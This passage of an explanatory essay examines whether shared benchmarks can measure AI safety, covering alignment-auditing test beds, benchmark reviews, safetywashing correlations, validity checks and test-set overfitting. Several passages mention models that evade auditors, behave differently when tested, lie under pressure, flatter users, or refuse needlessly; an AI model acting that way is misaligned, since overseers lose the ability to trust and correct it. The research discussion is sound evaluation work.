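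The same history supports Ngo in another way. The ImageNet contest identified a good idea but did not produce it, since the idea was already more than twenty years old. The winning method was also very hard to understand. Church and Hestness welcomed shared tests as an improvement on debates dominated by the "Highest Paid Person's Opinion", but worried that papers in their field had come to depend on scores and little else. They wrote that machine learning had become so powerful and so opaque that researchers might no longer even consider insight desirable. That would be a serious loss in alignment if Ngo is right that the field needs understanding most.

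*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in general, argues that researchers should value ideas above small leaderboard gains. It cites evidence that which method wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the methods themselves, and that random variation between training runs can exceed a reported gain. These findings are a good reason to distrust narrow leads, but less of a reason to distrust a lead of ten percentage points, like the one in 2012.

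Ngo's objection is strongest for the conceptual research that Carlsmith expects to be hardest to evaluate, such as working out how an AI system might come to have dangerous goals. Building auditing tools is closer to ordinary experimental work. Researchers could reasonably use a score to choose between two auditing tools, but they could not use it to decide whether auditing is the right thing to work on.

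### Test beds and all-or-nothing tools

Marks had asked for objections to his metric, and Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger raised some. Greenblatt's main worry was that the test beds would not resemble the most dangerous cases. A tool that made it easier to question today's models might score well but be useless against a model that is good at keeping secrets. He thought there was a decent chance that very powerful models would also be bad at keeping secrets, but then they would be much easier to audit anyway.

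He also worried about using an AI system as the auditor. A tool might raise the AI's success rate by sparing it work that it does badly but that a human auditor could do by trying harder. The best tool for an AI auditor might then not be the best one for a person.

Another commenter on Marks's essay would hesitate to call a new model aligned after it passed an audit, even if that audit had found every planted fault in earlier tests. A dangerous model might be working against its auditors, so they should expect it to exploit whatever the audit misses. Speech researchers did not have this problem, because their recordings did not adapt to the recogniser.

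Roger expected each auditing tool to work almost always or almost never on a given model, and he doubted that progress in auditing would be gradual. He wrote that capability researchers often combine tricks that each add a couple of percentage points to a score, and that a gain on one benchmark usually comes with gains on others. In auditing, he expected most of the value to come from building models that defeat every existing tool and finding tools that expose those models. Success might eventually consist of a collection of tricks that each work on one part of the problem.

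If Roger is right, a ranking could mislead people even if every score were accurate. Suppose one tool always finds half the kinds of planted fault and never finds the others, while a second tool does the reverse. Each scores 50 per cent. A third tool that finds 60 per cent of every kind of fault would rank first, but an auditor would do better with the first two, because together they find every fault. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring how much a tool adds to the ones auditors already have.

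Marks replied that he took intermediate scores more seriously than Roger did, but might change his mind if he thought about it more. A little evidence supports him, since Anthropic's agent found the hidden goal in some attempts and missed it in others. But that result comes from one model and depends partly on how well the agent used its tools. Even if each tool either worked or failed completely on each test bed, the average over many test beds could still rise gradually. AuditBench has 14 kinds of planted fault, so if they were equally common, a tool that reliably exposed one more kind would add about 7 points.

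### What safety benchmarks leave out

The evidence that safety tests are too crude comes mainly from reviews of published benchmarks. Yu and colleagues searched the leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and a library of unpublished papers, for benchmarks related to safety, which they defined broadly enough to include bias and privacy. They read the papers in batches, noticed after 160 benchmarks that they were learning nothing new about methods, and continued to 210 to make sure. One researcher recorded how each benchmark worked and another checked the entry. This is a good way to find the range of existing practices, but the sample is not random, and the reviewers describe their counts as indicative.

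They sorted the benchmarks by whether the designers already knew about a risk and how well researchers understood it:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that designers know and understand | 170 (81%) | Giving in to a fixed list of known tricks |
| New forms of a failure that designers expect | 33 (16%) | Giving in to tricks that software invents during the test |
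| Failures that researchers understand but safety tests usually omit | 5 (2%) | Making mistakes on data unlike the training data |
| Failures that nobody foresaw | 2 (1%) | Copying one another when several AI agents interact |

The 81 per cent would matter less if people used these benchmarks only to compare ways of preventing the failures they cover. ImageNet had a fixed list of categories too. The figure matters a great deal when someone treats a high score as evidence that a model is safe, because the most serious failure may be one the benchmark doesn't cover. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they left out.

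Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. Thirty-six graded failures by severity, but only 14 of these based their grades on earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The rest relied on their designers' judgement or a language model's, or gave no reason for their grades. Most of the benchmarks (143) tested models on single exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots.

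Bean and colleagues ran a larger and more selective review. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and experts chose the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Only 16.0 per cent of the 445 used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Two experts independently answered the same questions about 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately well, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

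Only about 36 of these benchmarks tested alignment. Most of the others tested capabilities, which have improved enormously despite poor benchmarking. But people can usually tell whether a model has become better at writing code even if the benchmark is bad, whereas they can't easily tell whether it has become less likely to do something disastrous.

### Why risk needs both likelihood and severity

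Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the consequences would be. For a chatbot, the calculation for each kind of failure is:

expected harm = how often the situation arises × how often the chatbot fails in it × harm done by each failure

Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two chatbots. It sends each one 500 messages from irritable customers, to see whether it replies rudely, and 500 questions about medicines, to see whether it recommends a dangerous dose. The pharmacy decides that one dangerous dose is as bad as 1,000 rude replies. It also knows that one conversation in 10 involves an irritable customer, and one in 10,000 involves a risky question about doses.

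| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Rude replies, out of 500 | 40 | 5 |
| Dangerous doses, out of 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Overall failure rate | 4% | 1% |
| Harm on the test, in rude replies | 40 | 5,005 |
| Expected harm per million conversations, in rude replies | 8,000 | 2,000 |

B has the lower failure rate, but A looks far safer once the pharmacy considers severity. B looks better again once the pharmacy also considers how often each situation arises, because a million conversations would include only about 100 risky questions, and B would answer about one of them dangerously.

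Even this depends on a value judgement. If the pharmacy thought a dangerous dose was as bad as 10,000 rude replies, B's expected harm would rise to 11,000 and A would be the better choice. The test is also too small to show which chatbot is better. A chatbot that passes all 500 questions about doses could still fail 0.6 per cent of such questions in general, which would raise A's expected harm to 14,000.

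Yu and colleagues made similar calculations for real models. In one, they started with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6 per cent failure rate on a benchmark's copyright tests. They multiplied this by estimates of how often users try to get round a model's safeguards, how often infringement leads to legal action, how many queries a medium-sized service receives and how much courts award. This gave a cost of about $10,000 a year, which could be hundreds of times higher for a very large service or with unusually heavy damages. They could at least base these guesses on records of lawsuits and chatbot conversations, whereas nobody has comparable records for a model that sabotages its developers' research.

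Their test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress shows the effect of exposure. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated harm was about 14 times greater for OpenAI's model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health official could use the harm estimates to decide which company to approach first, but a researcher could not tell from them which company had the better safety method.

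Comparing methods is often easier than assessing a system's total risk. Suppose researchers test two ways to stop the same chatbot from recommending dangerous doses of medicine, and one leaves half as many dangerous answers as the other. It should also leave half as much harm from dangerous doses, however common the questions are and however heavily the researchers weight each mistake. This assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that neither method causes another problem, such as making the chatbot refuse ordinary questions about medicines. So a pass rate can be good enough for ranking methods against one well-defined failure. Problems arise when researchers combine different failures into a single safety score.

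### Whether safety tests agree with one another

In all three contests that persuaded sceptics, the ranking also held outside the original test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep the same ranking across benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or tightly bunched scores before comparing the rankings.

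Capability benchmarks in the same group usually produced similar rankings, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, recognise unsafe content or show bias, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero and sometimes negative. A company could therefore rank near the top for "refusal" on one test and near the bottom on another.

A benchmark's design also had a surprisingly large effect on its rankings. Desai and her colleagues compared benchmarks for racial and gender bias, and found that a benchmark's ranking for race was more like its ranking for gender than like another benchmark's ranking for race. Benchmarks that used a language model to mark free-form answers also tended to agree with one another, even when they were meant to measure different things.

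Desai and colleagues suggest that safety may consist of several properties that have little to do with one another, rather than concluding that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare it to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs. The signs need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. But safety researchers, unlike doctors, have not agreed on what to add up. Until they do, a method that comes first on one safety benchmark may well not come first on another.

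### Word error rate was crude too

Speech researchers also relied on a score, word error rate, that ignored how serious each error was. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a missing filler word counts as one error, and so does a missing negation, which can change the meaning of a sentence. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the score was a poor match for people's judgements of transcripts. Yet tests based on this score helped to settle the dispute between hand-written rules and statistical methods. A score evidently doesn't need to measure everything people care about to show which approach works better.

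However, word error rate had advantages that many safety scores lack. Everyone agreed that a wrong word was a mistake, even if they disagreed about how much it mattered. The name also describes what the score counts, so nobody had to argue about whether it measured "understanding". Designers of safety tests could likewise report "resistance to 400 known tricks" instead of "safety", which would leave much less to dispute.

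The formula also stopped competitors from improving their scores by trading one kind of error for another, because it counted invented words as well as missed ones. Safety researchers face a similar trade-off, since a model can get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests by refusing everything. Some benchmarks measure needless refusals separately, and Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these benchmarks. A combined score would expose the trade-off, but its designers would have to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. Speech researchers could agree to count all wrong words equally because little depended on the choice, but a parent, a doctor and an AI company might weigh refusals very differently.

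The crudeness of safety scores is a good reason to reject only the broad ones, which combine different kinds of failure using weights that nobody has agreed on. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Marks's metric, because an agent either finds a planted fault or does not. Greenblatt's worry about unrealistic test beds is a more serious problem for it. Many people also want to know whether an AI system will ever make a disastrous mistake, which word error rate never had to establish for speech recognisers.

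### The questions in dispute

Supporters and critics of shared safety scores disagree about five main questions:

1. **What do the scores measure?** Supporters can accept a crude score as long as it puts methods in the right order. Critics doubt that most safety scores do even this, and some suspect that they mainly reflect how capable a model is.
2. **Does competition spoil them?** Marks says that researchers in other parts of machine learning could game their metrics but mostly don't. Ngo expects proxies for alignment to be bad ones, and fears that junior researchers will pursue them instead of trying to understand the problem.
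3. **Do models behave differently when someone is testing them?** A speech recogniser works the same way in a test as in use. A language model may be able to tell the difference, in which case good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
4. **Do right answers exist?** Researchers know the right answer when they have planted a fault themselves. They do not have a complete list of the faults that arise naturally in a commercial model, so they cannot tell how many an auditor has missed.
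5. **Whose judgement counts?** Ngo wants researchers to rely on their own, while Marks wants a test that they can all use. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks already give well-funded companies too much influence over what counts as a good or safe model. They also describe how one automatic classifier became an accepted standard for judging whether text is toxic, despite its known biases. If they are right, researchers could agree on a safety score and still not persuade the people whom AI systems affect.

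## Whether safety scores measure more than general ability

A larger model usually does better than the one before it on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and much else. If its safety score also rises, the company that trained it may announce that the model is safer, although the score may have risen only because the model is better at answering questions of any kind. Critics use the term safetywashing for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to tell which safety tests allow this. The idea for the study came from Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier urged safety researchers to build benchmarks.

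### Comparing a safety test with general ability

The method starts with a table of models and their scores on ability tests. The example below has five imaginary models, two ability tests and three safety tests. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Moral questions | Resisting tricks | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 52 | 80 | 70 |
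| C | 50 | 45 | 58 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 65 | 70 | 90 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 50 |

The researchers first put the ability tests on a common scale. They subtract the test's average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The maths scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's score of 20 becomes −1.5. The knowledge scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so A's score of 55 becomes −0.5.

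Next they use principal component analysis to combine the ability test scores into one. This method finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model (the first principal component). Two tests that rise together always get the same weight, 0.71, so model A's ability score is 0.71 × (−1.5 − 0.5), or −1.4. Models B, C, D and E score −0.4, −1.1, 0.7 and 2.1. With more tests the weights differ, and a test that correlates weakly with the rest gets a smaller weight.

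Finally, they compare the models' order on ability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula for n models is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

From best to worst, the models rank E, D, B, C, A on ability and E, D, C, B, A on moral questions. B and C each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0 for resisting tricks and −0.9 for avoiding flattery. A company could expect to raise its score on the moral questions just by training a more capable model, but not its score on the other two tests.

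### The results from 2024

Ren and colleagues compared the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests. A single ability score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. They treated a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that are meant to measure much the same thing.

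| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose with ability** | | |
| Judging everyday moral situations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Answering hard questions, for research on supervising very able models | QuALITY; GPQA | 0.89; 0.78 |
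| Coping with deliberately confusing text | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
| **Weak relation** | | |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33; 0.29; −0.37 |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| **Fell with ability** | | |
| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
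| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general ability. Hendrycks was hardly protecting his own work, since he had led the creation of ETHICS, which was one of them. But he also helped make WMDP, which followed general ability less closely.

Scores on tests of what a model knows about right and wrong mostly rose with general ability, while scores on tests of how it behaves mostly did not. This makes sense, because a model can pass an ethics exam and still flatter its users. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without checking it against measurements, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which scores would rise with ability.

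The result for supervision research is less damaging than it looks. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, and its designers hoped researchers would use it to study how experts can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. A model's own score on the questions naturally reflects its knowledge rather than how well experts supervised it.

How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time, and another is always 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.05, because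 the measure also rewards getting more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because all 26 models were open models from 2024 or earlier and none would count as strong today. The sample was also small. Even if the 26 models had been unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about 5 per cent of the time, and eight of them were different sizes of the same model, Qwen 1.5.

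### Newer models

Later researchers have found several safety properties that do not simply improve with ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model will, when pressured, state something it believes is false. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 0.87), but honesty fell (−0.60).

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents choose unsafe actions. Its safety score had a correlation of only about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, which it used to measure general ability. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment. Researchers have therefore used it to measure both alignment and the general ability that safety is supposed to differ from.

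Some 2026 models also score higher than others on capability without being much better at avoiding harm. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply human rights to people's lives, scored 15 models on both. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 0.54 points higher on capability than any other model, but it scored barely higher on avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which was more than a point behind it on capability.

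For AI agents, whether a safety score measures more than general ability depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and general knowledge was 0.71 when the researchers gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised safe records. The 0.16 figure had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so correlations from small samples should be treated with caution.

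R-Judge's official score has a more basic fault. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues ranked.

These results show that people can build safety tests on which a bigger model does not automatically score better. Because the researchers mostly chose or designed different tests, we can't conclude that scores on fewer than half of safety tests now follow general ability.

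### Should researchers ignore what scale improves?

Ren and colleagues propose that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater scale will not solve. If larger models will soon avoid common misconceptions anyway, a researcher who spends two years on that problem may achieve nothing lasting. They want designers of new safety tests to report how closely scores correlate with general ability, and to look for safety properties that are separate from ability. They also want developers to claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved by more than the gain in ability would explain.

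This is sensible advice for choosing a research topic, but a property can matter for safety and still improve with ability. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose because it knows little about medicines is unsafe, and a more knowledgeable one would make that mistake less often. The improvement may also come too late or stop before the model is safe. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it could be 0.9 even if the best model still gave dangerous advice in one answer out of ten.

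A correlation across models also provides very little evidence about whether a safety method works. Suppose a new training method added 10 points to every model's score on the moral questions in the earlier example. The correlation with ability would still be 0.9, even though the method had improved all five models' scores without making the models more capable. Successful safety work could even produce a correlation, if the companies with the most capable models also put the most effort into making them safe.

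Some evidence suggests that developers' choices affect safety scores separately from general ability. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.62 to −0.79 between ability and resistance to jailbreaks among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The correlation was much weaker among chat models, probably because developers had trained many of them to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues extended part of their study to about 40 models from 12 developers, and found that models with similar general knowledge differed in safety depending on who had made them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety was close to zero on average. Neither result proves cause and effect, since developers' models differ in many other ways.

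The obvious way to separate safety gains from general ability is to compare methods on the same starting model. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers use it this way. But they think such a norm is too weak, because once a score becomes popular, people will raise it by the easiest means. They cite research on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, where early researchers adjusted their scores for general accuracy but later ones moved away from this practice. Yet they also note that researchers commonly hold the model constant when studying how to detect inputs unlike the training data.

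A referee could turn the norm into a rule, as the organisers of the speech tests did with their standard training set. Marks's proposal for auditing has a similar rule that every tool must be given to the same AI agent. A more capable agent would probably find more planted faults, but that would not give any one tool an unfair advantage. The case for avoiding tests whose scores rise with general ability is therefore strong when people compare models, but much weaker when they compare methods under controlled conditions.

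Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with general ability does not guarantee that a safety test is good. A test that marked answers at random would also have almost no correlation with ability.

### Two kinds of validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two kinds of evidence about what a test measures. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less well with tests of different properties. If an honesty test ranks models just as a maths test does, it may not be measuring honesty. Researchers need both checks, because scores assigned by rolling dice would pass the discriminant check but fail the convergent one.

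A strong negative correlation with general ability is as bad for discriminant validity as a strong positive one. WMDP tests a model's knowledge and treats fewer correct answers as safer, so it still measures knowledge. Companies cannot easily use it for safetywashing, because more capable models usually get worse safety scores, but that does not show that it measures something separate from ability.

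Desai and colleagues applied both checks to 56 benchmarks. Researchers normally compare a new test with one that others have already validated, but hardly any AI benchmark has been validated. Desai's team therefore sorted the benchmarks into four kinds of ability and seven kinds of safety, based on what the designers said they measured, and compared the groups.

Safety tests often failed the convergent check because their rankings disagreed. By contrast, rankings on knowledge tests agreed with rankings on reasoning tests about as well as rankings on two reasoning tests agreed with each other. This weakens the case for testing reasoning and knowledge separately, but it supports Ren's decision to sum up general ability in one number.

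Many safety tests failed the discriminant check too. Rankings for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to ability rankings than to other rankings in their own group. Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether each hidden answer was right. They first assumed that one trait explained a model's results on both benchmarks, then allowed a separate trait for each. They scored the predictions by how often a right answer got a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, allowing separate traits should give better predictions.

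| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two ability tests | 1.2 |
| An ethics test and an ability test | 1.2 |
| Two safety tests with the same stated aim | 3.2 |
| A test of refusing harmful requests and a test of needless refusals | 6.2 |

By this measure, an ethics test had as much in common with an ability test as two ability tests had with each other.

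The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a safety score can partly measure general ability. In one example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score was more strongly related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that companies releasing a new model often report this score as their only measure of bias.

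The findings held when they analysed 27 models released before October 2024 separately from 26 later ones. This is the best evidence that the problem Ren's team identified persisted in later models.

### Does HarmBench measure one tendency?

A benchmark can measure something other than general ability and still mix several properties. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for this mixing in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those, models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items, so the scores no longer distinguished one model from another. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67 per cent, left enough room for scores to differ.

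The audit used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Of these items, 199 directly request something harmful, 99 place such a request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two language models had marked every reply, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. This helps avoid mistaking items that differ only in difficulty for items that test different subjects. If HarmBench measures one tendency to refuse, a single number for each model should be enough to predict which items it passes.

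One number per model was not enough to predict the results well. The researchers hid 20 per cent of the results and compared predictions of them by log loss, which is lower when a prediction gave a higher probability to what happened. The best version with one number per model had a log loss of 0.322. Giving each model three numbers, one for each type of item, reduced this to 0.258. Roughly speaking, the typical probability given to the true result rose from 72 to 77 per cent.

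Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Models' tendencies on direct requests and on requests in context correlated at 0.79, but their tendencies on copyright correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text, so a model could pass without refusing anything. When they removed the copyright items, two numbers still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

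They also asked whether models from different companies with the same overall tendency to refuse did equally well on each item. Between OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11, they found differences on 13 items. When they matched models separately within each type of item, only one difference remained. Someone comparing the two companies' overall scores could therefore mistake a difference in, say, handling copyright for a difference in willingness to help with a crime. The researchers warn that their matching could have hidden some real differences between the companies.

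The audit is a stronger argument for reporting copyright results separately than for abandoning HarmBench. The other two types of item have a correlation of 0.79, which suggests that they measure closely related but not identical tendencies. This result applies only to the models audited and to Stanford's scoring method, which differs from HarmBench's.

### Which tests pass

The table judges each kind of test as a way of comparing models.

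| Kind of test | Separate from general ability? | Do similar tests agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing harmful requests | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Honesty under pressure | Not fully: falls as training computing power rises | Not yet known |
| Avoiding flattery | No: fell with ability in 2024 | Not yet known |
| Social bias | Depends on the test; BBQ accuracy follows reasoning | Often not |
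| Dangerous knowledge | No: falls steeply with ability | Not yet known |
| Moral knowledge | No | Less than they agree with ability tests |
| Common misconceptions | No | Better classed as a knowledge test |

Only tests of needless refusals clearly pass both checks, and needless refusals are more a nuisance than a danger. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests do next best. Wang and colleagues found that scores on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for general knowledge. That is encouraging, but it comes from 19 models, and the plausible range is 0.17 to 0.97.

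Scaling up models has not reliably made them flatter users less or stay honest under pressure, so both behaviors are promising subjects for research. But independent teams need to build rival tests and check whether they rank models in the same order before anyone treats a score on either behavior as a general measure of honesty.

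## Whether competing on a test makes its scores misleading

Suppose companies compete on a public test of how well chatbots resist 400 known tricks for extracting dangerous advice. One company could try 200 versions of its chatbot and enter the luckiest. The tricks are on the internet, so they could get into the training data, and the chatbot could memorise responses to them. Or it could learn to refuse every question that mentions drugs, including a nurse's question about a safe dose of morphine.

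These failures are fitting the test items (the lucky version), leakage (the memorised responses) and missing the goal (the needless refusals). Testing with new tricks would expose the first two but not the third, because the chatbot would refuse the new tricks too.

### How much luck the best score can contain

Luck has a known limit if researchers choose all their methods before seeing any scores and the test items are a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one method's score on n items is wrong by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). With k methods, the chance that at least one score is that far out is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number d and solving for e gives a margin of error that holds for every score at once, with probability 1 − d:

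margin = √(ln(2k ÷ d) ÷ (2n))

For 1,000 methods and a d of 0.05, the margin is about 1 percentage point with 50,000 items and 16 points with 200. The number of methods matters much less than the number of items. Testing a million methods instead of 1,000 would widen either margin by less than a third.

In practice, researchers use the scores to decide what to try next. The worst-case error then grows roughly like √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of methods tested and n is the number of test items. For 1,000 methods and 50,000 items, that is about 14 percentage points.

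An entrant who knows nothing about the answers can get a high score by submitting many guesses and seeing how each one scores. Suppose the entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 200 yes-or-no questions. Some score above 50 per cent by luck. The entrant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers would get about 90 per cent on this test and 50 per cent on new questions. On a test with 50,000 questions, the same method would get only 53 per cent. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) analyses a refined version that gives more weight to the higher-scoring sets.

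| Test items | Margin for 1,000 methods chosen in advance | Worst case if each choice depends on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 point | About 14 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | About 32 points |
| 200 | 16 points | No useful limit |

Ordinary tuning does much less harm than a deliberate attack. The blogger levon003 simulated a test of 100 items on which researchers tried 24 settings of one program and published the best score. Over 600 runs, the published score exceeded the program's true accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

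### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019 researchers had been tuning programs on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years. To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check them under the original instructions. They then ran existing programs on 10,000 of the new pictures, allowing one answer per picture:

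| Program | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| The Toronto network of 2012 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| A program with hand-designed features | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures than on the old ones, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But each point of improvement on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7. If later programs had mainly learned the quirks of the old pictures, their advantage over earlier programs should have shrunk on the new ones.

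Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. They made three versions of the test from the same pool, which differed in how many workers had agreed that a picture showed the object. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on the version with average agreement of 73 per cent and rose by 2 on the version with 93 per cent. All the pictures had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include moved the scores by 14 points. The experiment cannot rule out overfitting that inflated every program's score by the same amount, but that would not have misled anyone about which program was better.

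### Kaggle and ImageNot

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, allows a cleaner check. It usually splits each contest's test items at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit answers to all the items without knowing which are which, and see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. Since both parts come from the same pool, harder items in one part can't explain a gap between the two scores.

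*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 points, and private scores were about as likely to be higher as lower. The gaps were usually small even among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit. Of the five contests with unusually large gaps, one had not split its items properly and the other four had very small tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

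One of the four "small" tests had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A safety test with thousands of prompts written from a handful of templates could have the same weakness.

Even a mild effect can change who wins a close contest. In a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data, the team with the best public score came eighth on the private data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had said it adjusted its program semi-automatically to raise the public score.

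Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked in *ImageNot* whether the designs that won on ImageNet would also have won on a different dataset. Like the ImageNet contest, their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but none of the categories are the same. Software chose the pictures from the web by matching their captions to the categories, and nobody checked the matches, so many labels are wrong.

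They then trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch, from the Toronto network to models of the 2020s, with the same tuning budget for each. The best design got about 60 per cent right, compared with 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over the Toronto network, as a proportion of its accuracy, were also nearly identical on both (a correlation of 0.99).

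This is strong evidence that high ImageNet scores reflected better methods rather than a fit to ImageNet's own pictures. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had become popular, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular.

### Why the damage was mild

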